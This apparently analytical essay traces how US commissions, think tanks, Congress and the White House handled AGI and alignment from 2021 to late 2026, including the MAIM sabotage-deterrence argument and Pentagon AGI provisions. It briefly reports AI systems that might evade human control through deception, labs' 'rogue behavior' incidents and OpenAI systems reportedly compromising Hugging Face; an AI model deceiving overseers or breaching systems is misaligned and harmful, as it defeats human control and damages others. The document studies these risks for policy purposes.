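Horvitz had changed his assessment of the technology by March 2023, when he and 13 colleagues, nearly all from Microsoft, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper describing a long series of informal tests of GPT-4. They gave the model problems in mathematics, law, medicine and programming, and concluded that one could reasonably view it as an early and incomplete form of AGI. In January 2021, a draft by Horvitz and the other 14 commissioners had put the breakthroughs decades away.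 When thousands of people called for a six-month pause in spring 2023, he said he would prefer more research, and even faster research. In 2025 he criticized a proposal to ban state regulation of AI, arguing that guidance and controls help the field advance.

Matheny moved further from the commission's recommendations than either of them. He worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and in 2022 became head of RAND, a research organization that advises the government. In April 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that companies should have to report very large computing clusters, training runs and models. He also wanted cloud providers to verify customers' identities before letting them train large models. The final report had not proposed such duties for private developers. His proposals make it more plausible that he would have supported a stronger passage on AGI in 2021, though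 he might also have changed his mind after seeing the models released since then.

### "Since our early days"

SCSP's staff published *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues, 2024) in September 2024 and updated it that November. The paper introduces AGI as a subject that "many on our team have been tracking since our early days" with the commission.

The paper describes three trends. In the first, language models improve as companies spend more on computing power and data. In the second, which covers 18 groups of techniques, separate abilities such as planning, memory, reasoning and the use of software tools improve and combine. In the third, the underlying technologies, from chips to energy supply, advance and make everything else faster or cheaper. The paper predicts that the three trends will merge into a fourth.

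The commissioners had not taken a side on whether AI would become general through a few breakthroughs or one skill at a time. Maykish and colleagues focus mostly on the skill-by-skill view. They also quote much nearer dates. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said AGI could arrive as soon as 2025, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested 2026 or 2027. The staff expected leaps within 12 to 18 months.

If many of them really had tracked AGI since 2019, then someone chose to give it only a short passage in a background chapter of the final report, with no action plan. That would reflect slightly worse on the commission than ignorance, because they had two years to ask what could go wrong.

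The claim is weak evidence, though. The staff made it in 2024, when an early interest in AGI had come to reflect well on people, and "tracking" could mean anything from writing memos to reading the news. The claim also fits the forecast in the January draft, because an analyst can follow a technology closely and still think it is decades away. An internal paper on AGI from 2019 or 2020 would be much stronger evidence.

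Maykish and colleagues also reinterpreted the commission's wording. They set out four stages: today's AI, an intermediate "more-general" stage, AGI that disrupts whole sectors of the economy, and superintelligence. They credit the commission with discussing the second stage. But in 2021 the commissioners had used "more general" AI and AGI as two names for the same direction of research. By treating "more general" AI as a separate stage, the staff made the 2021 passage look like an accurate forecast of what had happened since.

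They say little about risk. They mention that AI could run cyberattacks that turn off the power in Washington, and that AGI will disrupt the economy "positively and negatively". They describe Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, but only as one of the 18 groups of techniques that make AI more capable, and the list does not include alignment as a problem.

Two of the staff's examples of progress are odd choices for an organization that Schmidt chaired, because he had named the same developments as reasons to stop. The staff describe agents that learn from each other and "even develop their own language", and call machine learning without human direction "an exciting match" for the way people learn. In a magazine interview that spring, Schmidt had said that we should pull the plug if agents started to communicate in a language people couldn't understand. In December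 2024 he told ABC News that once a system can improve itself, people need to think seriously about unplugging it.

In November 2024 Schmidt also published *Genesis*, with Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, and Kissinger, who had died a year earlier. They worried that countries racing for the most powerful AI might attack each other to avoid losing, and asked how people could give machines human values. Schmidt raised both concerns again in 2025, but the risk of attack influenced his recommendations much more.

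### A plan to win

In January 2025 SCSP addressed a six-page memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, to the incoming Trump administration. The memo, which SCSP also published online as *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, sets out "Big Ideas" for winning the AGI competition with China.

The staff thought the United States had the best-performing models but China was better organized. They noted that private investors had put almost nine times as much into American AI as into Chinese AI in 2023, while China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States. China also had at least two national institutes whose stated aim was AGI, while the United States had no national program called an AGI program.

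SCSP said that "the next level of AGI" was due that year. For its definition of AGI, the memo cites a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, who rank general systems on a scale from "emerging" to "superhuman" and put the chatbots of 2023 at the bottom. On that scale, a country can already have AGI and still be racing to reach the next level. SCSP's sources for the date were a blog post by Altman, whose company was trying to build AGI, and a magazine article by Bajraktari.

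The main proposals were:

- several parallel "moonshot" programs, modeled on efforts such as the Manhattan Project;
- a large AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, under a general;
- a six-month steering committee that would report to the President, and a small team of strategists in the Vice President's office;
- a national bank to finance infrastructure;
- a set of options for the President to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others turn against the United States;
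- export controls and tighter security, to keep source code, model weights and chip designs from rivals.

Several of these, including the export controls and the role for the Vice President, are the commission's ideas with AGI in place of AI. The crash programs are new. The commissioners had contrasted AI with the Manhattan Project in 2019, but two months before the memo, another federal commission had called for a program like the Manhattan Project for AGI.

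The memo does not discuss alignment or whether an AGI system might resist the people running it. It comes closest to discussing safety in a line on cooperation with other countries, which proposes joint research and common standards "to mitigate global risks". It mentions controllable AGI only when describing Chinese research. One of the two institutes it describes is working on "safe and controllable AGI systems", which SCSP cites as evidence of China's ambition.

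The memo covers China's 5G masts and the history of cyber policy under President Reagan, so it had room to discuss misalignment. The DeepMind paper that SCSP relied on lists misalignment among the risks of fully autonomous AI, so the subject was in the staff's own source material. In fairness, six pages for a new president must concentrate on a few decisions, and the security measures would also help against an AI that tried to copy itself elsewhere.

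### The case for sabotage

Two months later, in March 2025, SCSP's chairman, Schmidt, argued against its central recommendation in *Superintelligence Strategy*. He published the paper with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. TechCrunch reported in *Eric Schmidt argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI* that the three thought the United States should not start a crash program to build AI with superhuman abilities.

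Their argument begins with how China would respond to such a program. Suppose satellites show a huge American computing center in the desert, and Chinese spies learn that it is meant to build superintelligence. If the project succeeds, the United States might be able to disarm China, and if the builders lose control of the system, it might harm everyone, including China. China has a strong reason to stop the project in either case, so it doesn't need to know which outcome is more likely.

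China would also have the means to act against an American project. It could start by stealing plans, then move on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run. If those failed, it could cut the power supply or bomb the buildings. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt.

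They wanted governments to make the standoff more stable. Each side should explain in advance what would provoke an attack and keep its data centers away from cities. The sides might also agree to inspections. The other two parts of the strategy are more familiar. Governments should keep advanced chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and the United States should stay competitive by making chips and drones at home.

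| | SCSP memo | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | American dominance | A balance in which no country can dominate |
| Crash program for AGI | Several | None, because rivals would sabotage it |
| Location of the computers | A military base near the capital | Remote places |
| Attacks on AI projects | An option for the United States | Something each side must expect from the other |
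| Keeping AI from hostile groups | Export controls and security | Similar measures, plus tracking of chips |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | One reason why rivals would intervene |

The row on attacks shows the memo's weakness most clearly. SCSP wanted the President to be able to destroy a rival's AGI system, but it did not consider that China might want the same option against a well-known cluster outside Washington. Schmidt and his coauthors assumed that China would want that option.

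Their own proposal has serious problems. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a country can wait for an attack and then retaliate. Under MAIM, a government must recognize a rival's bid for superintelligence and act before it succeeds. Such a bid is hard to recognize when companies develop AI for ordinary customers and improve it a little every few weeks. A government that misjudges the timing may start a war over a routine product improvement or attack too late to make a difference. Sabotage also gets harder as companies spread training across many sites or need less computing power for it.

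Even a perfect standoff that deterred a sudden race between governments would only provide more time, because engineers would still have to solve alignment before anyone could build superintelligence safely. The three recognized this, and discussed how operators might lose control of a fast loop of AI systems improving AI systems. The final report never connected loss of control to the rivalry with China in this way.

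RAND has since published another answer to the same problem, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They agree that an all-out race is dangerous for the United States, and blame the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a huge and lasting advantage. They would deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. The idea comes from the Cold War, when missile submarines that could survive a first strike made striking first less attractive. This strategy avoids threatening a rival's data centers, but it helps less if the danger is the AI system itself. Matheny did not write the paper, but AGI became a regular subject at RAND while he led it. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on competition over AGI, came partly from its Geopolitics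 of AGI Initiative.

### Where Schmidt stood by late 2026

In April 2025, at a conference on biotechnology that SCSP helped organize, Schmidt described what he called the "San Francisco consensus", the belief that AGI would arrive within three to five years and superintelligence soon after. He said computers were learning to improve themselves and would no longer have to listen to people. But in August he and Selina Xu, a technology analyst, wrote in the New York Times that nobody knew when AGI would arrive and that Silicon Valley should stop obsessing over it. They feared China would gain more by putting existing AI to use.

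He has not settled on either emphasis. In July, *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* (Sunil, 2026) reported on a warning from more than 200 economists and technology leaders, but the warning concerned AI's effects on the economy. In September, *Bivši šef Google* (Dnevnik.ba, 2026) quoted his advice to turn AI systems off if a time comes when people can't understand what they are doing. He had said nearly the same thing in 2024, so the quotation may be old.

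His most recent long interview, in October 2026, was with the fund that invests Norway's oil wealth. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), he said that humanity was witnessing the birth of a non-human intelligence, and that companies and states unable to adapt would be left behind. He described a cycle in which a company spends about six months building a leading model and two months testing it, and a newer generation makes it obsolete five months after release. A schedule like that puts heavy pressure on testing, but in the published account he treats the speed mainly as a challenge for managers and governments trying to keep up.

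Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has become more worried than Schmidt, at least in public. In November 2026, after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's Claude model, Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraints. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, also quotes him attacking the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable.

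### A second commission, and the same frame

In October 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, convened a new commission, which published its plan for American leadership, *US leadership in the age of AI*, in June 2026. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former member of Schmidt's staff, was one of the plan's three editors. Thirteen of the new commission's 19 members came from technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. That is a much larger share than on Schmidt's commission.

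The commissioners had far more reason than their predecessors to discuss AGI. They wrote that AI labs had released about 18 leading models during the commission's eight months of work, and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had changed the security landscape. Yet the term AGI appears only three times in the prose of their 50-page report. Two of those mentions refer to a race that, according to the report, has taken too much of Silicon Valley's attention, at the expense of getting AI into factories, hospitals and schools.

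The third mention is in a heading, "Risks of frontier models and AGI". The paragraph below it describes voluntary work by companies, more than 40 government evaluations of leading models, and a network of national institutes that test AI. It does not explain how the risks of AGI might differ from those of other models. The report comes closer to discussing loss of control in a later chapter, which warns that AI agents "risk undermining human control to a greater degree" than earlier systems. It also mentions a "kill switch", but in reference to the fear that Washington might cut off its allies' AI.

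Some of the Atlantic Council commissioners' recommendations would help people notice a dangerous system sooner. They wanted federal rules on reporting AI incidents, research on better ways to evaluate models, and a system for sharing test results with allies in real time. But they justified safety mainly as a condition for leadership, arguing that a serious failure could set the industry back by years and make the public reluctant to use AI. Schmidt's commissioners had defended testing in almost the same terms. The new commission also endorsed the old target of $32 billion a year for civilian AI research.

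The commission's leaders and staff mostly treated AGI as part of the competition with China. SCSP described AGI as the prize in that competition, while the Atlantic Council's commissioners treated the pursuit of it as a distraction from a broader contest. *Superintelligence Strategy* is the exception. Its case against a crash program depends on the possibility that an American victory could endanger both China and the United States. Schmidt signed the paper, but SCSP's memo shows that he had not persuaded his own staff of this argument by January 2025, and he may not have believed it himself by then.

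The Atlantic Council's commissioners improved on the 2021 argument in one respect, by explaining what a lead would be for. They wrote that staying ahead gives companies and governments time to strengthen their defenses before rivals have equally powerful hacking tools. The same reasoning could apply to alignment, since a country six months ahead could use that time for testing. It would need to decide beforehand which test results would make it stop, and neither the new commission nor SCSP proposed any such criteria.

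## Did the omission affect later policy?

The omission probably reduced the government's early planning for AGI, but it is unlikely to have changed the rules that AI companies face. The commissioners were good at getting specific proposals enacted, so a specific proposal about AGI would have had a fair chance of becoming law. But when Congress and the White House took up AGI, they were mostly responding to new AI systems rather than to advice.

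### What became law

Congress passed the defense act for fiscal 2021 over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. The act contained 19 of the commission's proposals, according to Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). ExecutiveGov (2021) gives the commission's own figure as "over 19". The 19 included tests of recruits' computational thinking and money for AI research outside defense. Rigler also credited the commission with a new cyberspace bureau at the State Department, whose tasks included making AI-driven conflict less likely.

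Others were pushing for some of the same measures as the commission. The act created a White House office to coordinate AI research, which opened on 12 January, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* (2021). But that office grew out of a separate bill from the House science committee. The act also provided for a plan to give researchers shared computing power, and the Stanford institute HAI claimed some of the credit in *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The commission had wanted something similar, so it's hard to say whose idea prevailed.

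The commission's influence on the fiscal 2022 act is easier to document. Vote Smart's *Langevin Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security* reproduces Representative Jim Langevin's announcement that a House committee had adopted 11 amendments implementing the commission's recommendations. Langevin had offered them with Elise Stefanik, the lawmaker behind the commission's creation. President Biden signed the act on 27 December 2021. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* lists courses on new technology for generals and admirals, new job categories for software and data specialists, and simpler contracts with AI companies, all of which resemble the commission's proposals. No provision on the list concerns AGI or alignment, although the commissioners had called for alignment research nine months earlier.

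Section 247 of the same act required the Secretary of Defense to say whether the Pentagon would carry out each recommendation the commission had addressed to it, and to give either a plan or a reason for refusing. The secretary had to report to Congress and brief it at least once a year in 2022 and 2023, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* notes that the briefings had to cover funding. The commission had not asked the Pentagon to prepare for losing control of an AI system, so Section 247 did not require the Pentagon to explain why it wasn't preparing for that.

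The evidence that the commission influenced chip policy is mixed. Congress authorized grants for chip factories in the fiscal 2021 act, two months before the final report, and funded them in August 2022. The Tech Transparency Project found that Schmidt and his associates played a major part in the 2022 law, which is evidence of Schmidt's influence, but the commission had closed by then. The Biden administration's export controls of October 2022 closely resembled the commission's recommendations. They covered chipmaking equipment, as the commission had recommended, and also the most advanced AI chips. However, Washington had been restricting sales to Chinese technology companies since before the commission made its first recommendations, so officials could have thought of the controls without the report.

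The commission mostly failed to get the research funding it wanted. According to CSIS, civilian AI research got about a fifth of what the commission had proposed for 2025.

The Batch, citing *Wired*, wrote that over 190 laws in 2021 included the commission's recommendations. That figure can't be right if "law" means an act of Congress, because the defense act of 27 December was only the 81st public law of that Congress. The number may count bills or separate provisions.

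According to the other figure, which circulates online, the government had carried out about 20% of the recommendations by December 2024. One source cited for it, Stanford HAI's summary, contains no percentage and describes an act from three years earlier. The other is a House task force report from December 2024. The figure is plausible. The commissioners had made roughly 150 recommendations by October 2020, so the 19 that Congress adopted that winter were already about 13%. But the final report repeated some of the earlier recommendations and added many more. Any percentage also depends on what counts as one recommendation and as carrying it out, so without a published list, 20% is a rough guess.

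### When Washington took up AGI

The executive branch had considered the problem in the White House research plan of 2016, before the commission existed. Sustained attention came only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2023 Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The order also covered models that might evade human control through deception, which describes loss of control without using the term. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

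Congress moved at about the same pace. Senators heard testimony on advanced AI in 2023, including Matheny's. In May 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group published a policy roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which encouraged committees to agree on a definition of AGI and study how likely it was and how dangerous it would be. The commission could have made the same request three years earlier.

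### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Six months later, on 19 November 2024, another federal body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, published 32 recommendations. The first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission, a permanent panel that advises Congress on relations with China, described AGI as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to MeriTalk. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The Pentagon would give AI projects its highest priority rating, "DX", which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others.

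None of the 32 recommendations deals with AI safety, alignment or evaluation, though the commissioners wanted government auditors to investigate the safety testing of consumer products and medical devices from China. It is strange to ask for reliable tests of those products but not of a machine that is supposed to outthink everyone. The comparison to the Manhattan Project is also odd, because that project was secret and built a weapon. If the commissioners wanted only to convey scale and urgency, the Apollo program would have worked just as well.

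The proposal can be defended. The commissioners feared that AGI would tilt the global balance of power, and China was investing in both civilian and military AI. If they were right, developing AGI second could be a disaster even if the technology worked perfectly. A single government program might also be easier to protect from spies than several private laboratories, and officials who fund a project can attach conditions to it, including safety tests. Since this panel's job is to study China, its members could reasonably leave alignment to others.

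That defense is weak because the panel didn't ask for any conditions. It also assumed a symmetrical race. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol, with about 80 participants, where panelists were skeptical of a traditional Manhattan Project for AI. They thought the United States had to consider China when planning its AI strategy, but pointed out that China was focusing more on spreading AI through existing industries than on being first to a breakthrough.

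Schmidt's commission bears little responsibility for this proposal. The US-China panel has its own members and mandate, and had been warning Congress about China for two decades. At most, the earlier commission failed to set a useful precedent. If its plan for AI leadership had come with conditions for building AGI safely, the panel would have had to adopt those conditions or visibly drop them.

### A steering committee with no staff

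Congress wrote AGI into the defense act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 1535 told the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, under the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain what the committee has to give Congress by 31 January 2027:

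- a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI, including systems that approach or achieve AGI;
- a forecast of the technologies that could lead to AGI;
- an analysis of what would happen if the Pentagon connected such systems to its networks;
- a strategy for oversight, with guardrails to preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse;
- an assessment of rivals' pursuit of AGI, the threats from it and ways to counter them.

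This closely resembles the recommendation on AGI that Schmidt's commissioners could have made but didn't. The arrangement is fragile. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to people with less authority, who will write something that satisfies Congress and postpone the hard questions. By the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the committee existed. Senator Jim Banks had asked the Pentagon in March for a briefing on it and suggested that it concentrate on competition with China.

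A second provision, Section 1533, requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The definition of "major" excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and systems still in research or testing. The requirement would therefore not cover a powerful experimental model that only a few dozen people use, even though that model might well be the Pentagon's most dangerous.

In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Schmidt's commissioners had argued in 2021 that delay was the greater danger with ordinary military AI, and Hegseth explicitly applied that argument to alignment.

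The next defense act was still unfinished in the autumn. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Basumallik and colleagues report that the drafts cover autonomous weapons, AI agents and how AI incidents are reported inside the Pentagon. Incident reports would help officials notice an early loss of control, whether or not anyone calls the system AGI.

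### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House acted mainly through executive orders and voluntary agreements. Trump signed the first of two orders, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It expanded federal oversight of advanced AI, largely because of fears about cyberattacks. Under the order, the government asks companies for access to advanced models a month before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

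The second order came on 29 September, along with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that at the event the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the accord, promising stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board supervision of advanced AI.

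Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence", so the Force is not specifically about machines that surpass people. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, and it answers to the President and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The report is therefore due around February 2027, close to the deadline for the Pentagon's steering committee.

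*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority. It still began by telling AI laboratories to report incidents of rogue behavior, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Such reports are among the most useful information a government could have about loss of control, and Schmidt's commission never asked for them. But a company can legally ignore the Force's instruction unless another statute requires it to report.

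The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), by a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, expects the six companies to form a self-regulatory body, as American brokerage firms do. It is fairly hopeful about this, but warns that nobody will trust the companies if they alone decide what safety means and who checks it. It suggests giving a national laboratory, allied governments and public-interest groups a say. It also expects the task force to check whether the companies' rules would hurt the United States in its competition with China, so safety rules would again have to be compatible with American competitiveness.

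### Baird's commission

On 23 October 2026, Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the Commerce Secretary, called for a new commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird 2026). By then, the leaders of the main AI companies were warning of catastrophe and asking for regulation. Baird thought this should end the debate about whether government needs to act and leave only the question of how.

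| | Schmidt's commission | Baird's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance AI for security and defense | Work out how government should respond to warnings of catastrophic risk |
| Subjects | Ten, starting with American competitiveness | Four: the federal role, the duties of developers and users, information sharing, and alliances |
| Companies | Investment, talent and incentives | Responsibilities, audits and enforcement |
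| China | A rival in an international competition | A rival developer with which to reach agreements |
| Loss of control | Not named, though the mandate left room for it | Named as a danger that China also wants to avoid |
| Members | 15, mostly executives, researchers and former officials | Committee leaders from Congress, former officials, companies, public-interest groups and independent experts |
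| Timetable | Final report two years after the first meeting | Initial report within six months |

The change in mandate matters more than the change in membership. Schmidt's commissioners were free to leave AGI aside, while Baird's would have to say what obligations developers have to the public and what happens if they don't meet them. Baird's commissioners could still do this badly, but they could hardly do it in a few paragraphs of a background chapter.

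Baird would include sitting members of Congress, who could introduce the commission's bills, and public-interest groups, which had little place on Schmidt's commission. AI developers would also have seats, but Baird doesn't say how many or what they would have to disclose about their investments, although similar questions led to lawsuits and ethics complaints over the first commission. Six months is also very short for a group with such different interests. Baird partly addresses this by asking for some measures immediately, including government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies.

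Baird cites as precedents a commission on intelligence after the Cold War, the 9/11 Commission, and a private task force that started work before the 9/11 Commission did. Baird doesn't include the national commission on AI that Congress had set up eight years earlier, or blame it for the government's lack of preparation. Basumallik and colleagues, who also complain that the Pentagon's timetable is too slow, don't mention the AI commission either.

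### Would a recommendation have made a difference?

The argument that the omission hardly mattered is that officials were responding to developments they could see, so a paragraph on the risks of general AI in the commission's 2021 report would have added little. Biden's order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Trump's first order responded to fears about AI-enabled hacking. His task force followed public calls for a slowdown and incidents in which, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI's systems compromised the technology company Hugging Face and institutions around the world.

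The government's record with earlier advice also suggests that it might have ignored a longer recommendation. The White House called for alignment research in 2016, and the commission called for it again five years later. Nothing in the AI provisions of the next defense act reflected the commission's recommendation.

That argument is strong for advice in general, but it isn't a fair test of this commission. The commission's successful proposals came with draft legislation and a named department, while its call for alignment research had neither. A better comparison is with the 19 recommendations in the fiscal 2021 act. Many of them covered dull subjects like personnel and training, and the public never demanded them.

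The commissioners could have proposed ideas like those from the Capitol forum. The Federation of American Scientists listed options that included warning signs based on what AI systems can do, independent testing, exercises that simulate a loss of control, and a coordinating center modeled on the one for counterterrorism. Participants called such steps "no-regrets" actions because they would be useful no matter when AGI arrived, so even commissioners who believed it was decades away could have endorsed most of them.

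Of these steps, a law making companies report large training runs would have been the most valuable, because a later president could not have revoked it alone, the way Trump revoked Biden's order. It would also have been the least likely to pass. In 2021 few people outside the field were worried about such training runs, and several commissioners worked for companies that would have had to report. More money for alignment research was realistic, but it would have been small compared with what the companies were about to spend on making their models more capable.

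A small office to watch for AGI was the most realistic option. It would have cost very little by Pentagon standards, and under Section 247 the Secretary of Defense would have had to accept it or explain in writing why not. Its first forecast might well have been as wrong as the commission's, but its staff would have had a list of warning signs to check when GPT-4 came out and some practice at briefing people who had never heard of alignment. They might also have been the obvious people for the White House to consult in 2023, when it had to write rules for advanced models quickly.

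The argument from events is persuasive for rules on companies, which probably had to wait until voters and executives were frightened, but less so for preparation inside the government, which doesn't depend on public alarm. The Pentagon's steering committee must give Congress its forecast of AGI by the end of January 2027. If Congress had created an office for this work in the fiscal 2022 act, that office could have delivered a forecast before ChatGPT was released.
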